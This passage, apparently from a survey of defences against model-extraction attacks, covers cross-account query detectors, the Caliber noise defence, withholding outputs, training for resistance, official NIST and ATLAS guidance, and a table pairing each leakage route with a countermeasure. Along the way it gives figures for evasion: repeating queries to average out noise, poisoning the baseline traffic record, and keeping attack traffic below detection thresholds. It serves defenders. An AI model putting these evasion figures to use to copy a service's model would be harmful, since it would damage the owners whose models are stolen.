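Across 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of groups of ordinary queries. It caught 59% of groups in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% when the attacker's share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25%. Large groups are essential. In a test on five of the combinations with an attacker's share of 5%, the detector caught 74.4% of groups of 1,500 queries and 1.2% of groups of 100.

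Liu and colleagues also let an attacker choose queries that looked more ordinary. In one test, this reduced detection of groups with 5% attack queries from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A patient attacker could instead try to add attack queries to the record of ordinary traffic. When they made up 5% of that record, the detector caught only 0.3% of groups with the same share of attack queries and raised false alarms on 63% of groups with none.

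These tests didn't cover shares below 5%, and Schwarzer and colleagues' attackers kept theirs at 1%. On a service with a million queries a day, 1% is 10,000 queries a day, enough for the averaging attack on λ. Monitoring across accounts therefore does most to slow large attacks, such as copying a language model, and less to protect a secret that takes few queries to recover.

### Caliber

Caliber (August 2026) tries to control how hard extraction is. When a detector flags an account, the service keeps answering but adds random noise to the model's scores before turning them into probabilities. Other customers get answers without the added noise.

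The same noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, because models differ in how far apart their scores are. Caliber therefore measures the gap between the two highest scores on many test inputs and takes the median, S. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, its relative strength is v = σ²/S². The share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives then follows a curve:

c + (1 − c)/(1 + (v/v₅₀)^p)

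The owner fits c, v₅₀ and p to the model, then solves for the noise that gives a chosen accuracy. If c is 0, p is 1 and v₅₀ is 0.9, v must be 0.3 to keep 75% of the advantage. A model with a median gap of 3.5 then needs noise of about 1.9, and one with a gap of 7 needs about 3.8. In tests on more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the resulting accuracy was typically within about 1% of the target.

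Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who repeats one query M times can't reduce the relative strength of the noise below v/M in the worst case. They tested the effect on a CIFAR-100 classifier set to keep 75% of its accuracy. Without a defence, the attacker's copy was 60.5% accurate.

| Queries per image | Copy's accuracy, fresh noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
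| 16 | 60.4% |

Sending each image 16 times removed nearly all the protection. For the attacker's 25,000 images, this took 400,000 queries and cost $40 at Amazon's price, compared with $2.50 for sending each image once. When the service calculated the noise from the input, so that repeats got the same answer, the copy stayed at 50.3% even with 16 repeats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates would get fresh noise, but they didn't measure how well that attack works.

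Returning only labels didn't remove the problem either. With enough internal noise to change many labels, a copy trained on one answer per image was 44.9% accurate. Training on the majority of 64 answers per image raised accuracy to 56.0%.

An honest customer whom the detector flags by mistake gets much less accurate answers. In a separate run at the same setting, the service's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 47.2%, while three copies trained on its answers were between 49.3% and 51.5% accurate. The thief's model was slightly better than the service the customer was using because training on many images averages out some of the noise. The noise also affected difficult images most, changing 73% of labels among the fifth of images where the model was least certain, compared with 43% overall.

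Caliber worked better against copies of a language model that answered multiple-choice questions. With 12,042 queries, the two larger copies did not improve on their scores from before the attack, and the smallest improved by 2.3 percentage points instead of 7.0.

Wang and colleagues describe Caliber as a way to make extraction harder, not prevent it, and recommend combining it with query limits. Caliber also depends entirely on the detector, so if 400 accounts never trigger an alarm, they receive no noise.

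### Releasing less

If the owner withholds the weights, the scores or an adjustable bias, the attacker has no noise to average away. Customers also know which feature is missing, so their loss is easier to see than it would be with noise.

Technical publications also reveal design choices. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that companies often train public architectures on private data. An attacker who finds the architecture in a paper or blog post can build a more realistic stand-in for the target. Altering the service's answers to hide that architecture is then wasted effort.

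### Training a model to resist extraction

The owner can also build resistance into the model. Kurian and Aysu's defence makes the units in a layer similar by adding the squared differences between the units' weights to the training loss.

Kurian and Aysu counted a network as secure if the attack failed within 48 hours. Attackers had previously extracted one network in about 3.5 hours. For this network, Kurian and Aysu calculated the chance that a random input would make the two most different units in the first layer behave differently. The defence reduced this chance from 0.74 to 0.0017, a factor of 435. If the attack time grows by the same factor, the attack would take about two months, so a 48-hour test can't show whether the defence prevents the attack or only slows it.

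The defence's developers say it doesn't improve theoretical security, and they tested it only on small fully connected networks. In NC State's press release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu expects that attackers will eventually find a way around it. The defence protects only the weights, so it's the wrong choice for an owner who wants to hide hyperparameters.

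Like this defence, DivQAT adds no computation when the model runs, which suits phones. An owner can combine it with methods that alter the model's scores. On traffic signs, adding DivQAT to one such method raised the copy's error from 51.7% to 59.4% without making the model less accurate. But DivQAT isn't designed to stop attackers who use only labels, and its tests didn't cover hyperparameter recovery.

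### What official guidance recommends

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives three examples of measures against extraction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: limiting queries, detecting suspicious queries, and designing systems that resist side-channel attacks. It warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around all of them. It also notes that differential privacy, as usually applied, does not guarantee protection against extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

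According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS's records, ATLAS suggests logging activity, limiting queries and obscuring outputs in four ways: showing fewer results, using less specific labels, reducing numerical precision and applying randomised smoothing. The four don't include switching at random between methods.

The evidence for showing fewer results and limiting queries is stronger than the evidence for reducing precision, which often still let attackers recover λ or build a useful copy of the model. MITRE also warns that some of an attacker's preparation happens offline and is therefore hard to stop. An owner who logs every query will see the 100 images an attacker sends to identify an architecture, but not the weeks of training that let the attacker interpret the answers.

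### Matching the defence to the leak

An owner should test the measures together, starting with the routes an attacker can use. The table lists the risks that remain when the attacker knows which measures are in place.

| Leakage route | First measure | Supporting measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights reveal λ | Keep the weights on the server | If customers need the file, round the weights and give everyone the same version | Errors partly cancel across many weights, and a short list of likely values narrows the search |
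| Scores reveal the weights, and then λ | Return labels or coarse bands | Refuse extreme inputs and limit queries across linked accounts | Labels still allow slower attacks |
| Repeated queries remove noise or expose switching | Fix the noise and the choice of method with a secret key, and treat similar inputs alike | Monitor traffic across accounts | The attacker can combine answers to many different inputs |
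| Answers reveal a network's architecture | Answer with replacement networks of a different design | Keep training data and technical details private | The replacements may imitate telltale behaviour, and some attributes show in a single label |
| A file on a device reveals the architecture and weights | Run the model on a server | If it must run offline, encrypt or disguise the file | An analyst can follow the calculation while the model runs |
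| Memory access, power use or emissions reveal the layers | Restrict physical access and avoid sharing machines with strangers | Hide memory accesses and shuffle operations | More measurements can overcome shuffling, and layer sizes may still show |
| A language model's interface reveals its width or sampling settings | Remove adjustable biases and withhold token probabilities | Add false dimensions to the scores | Timing and writing style can still give clues, and a public base model supplies the missing probabilities |
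| Many accounts collect answers to train a copy | Verify customers and limit their combined queries | Monitor groups of queries and add noise for suspicious accounts | A slow attack can hide in ordinary traffic |
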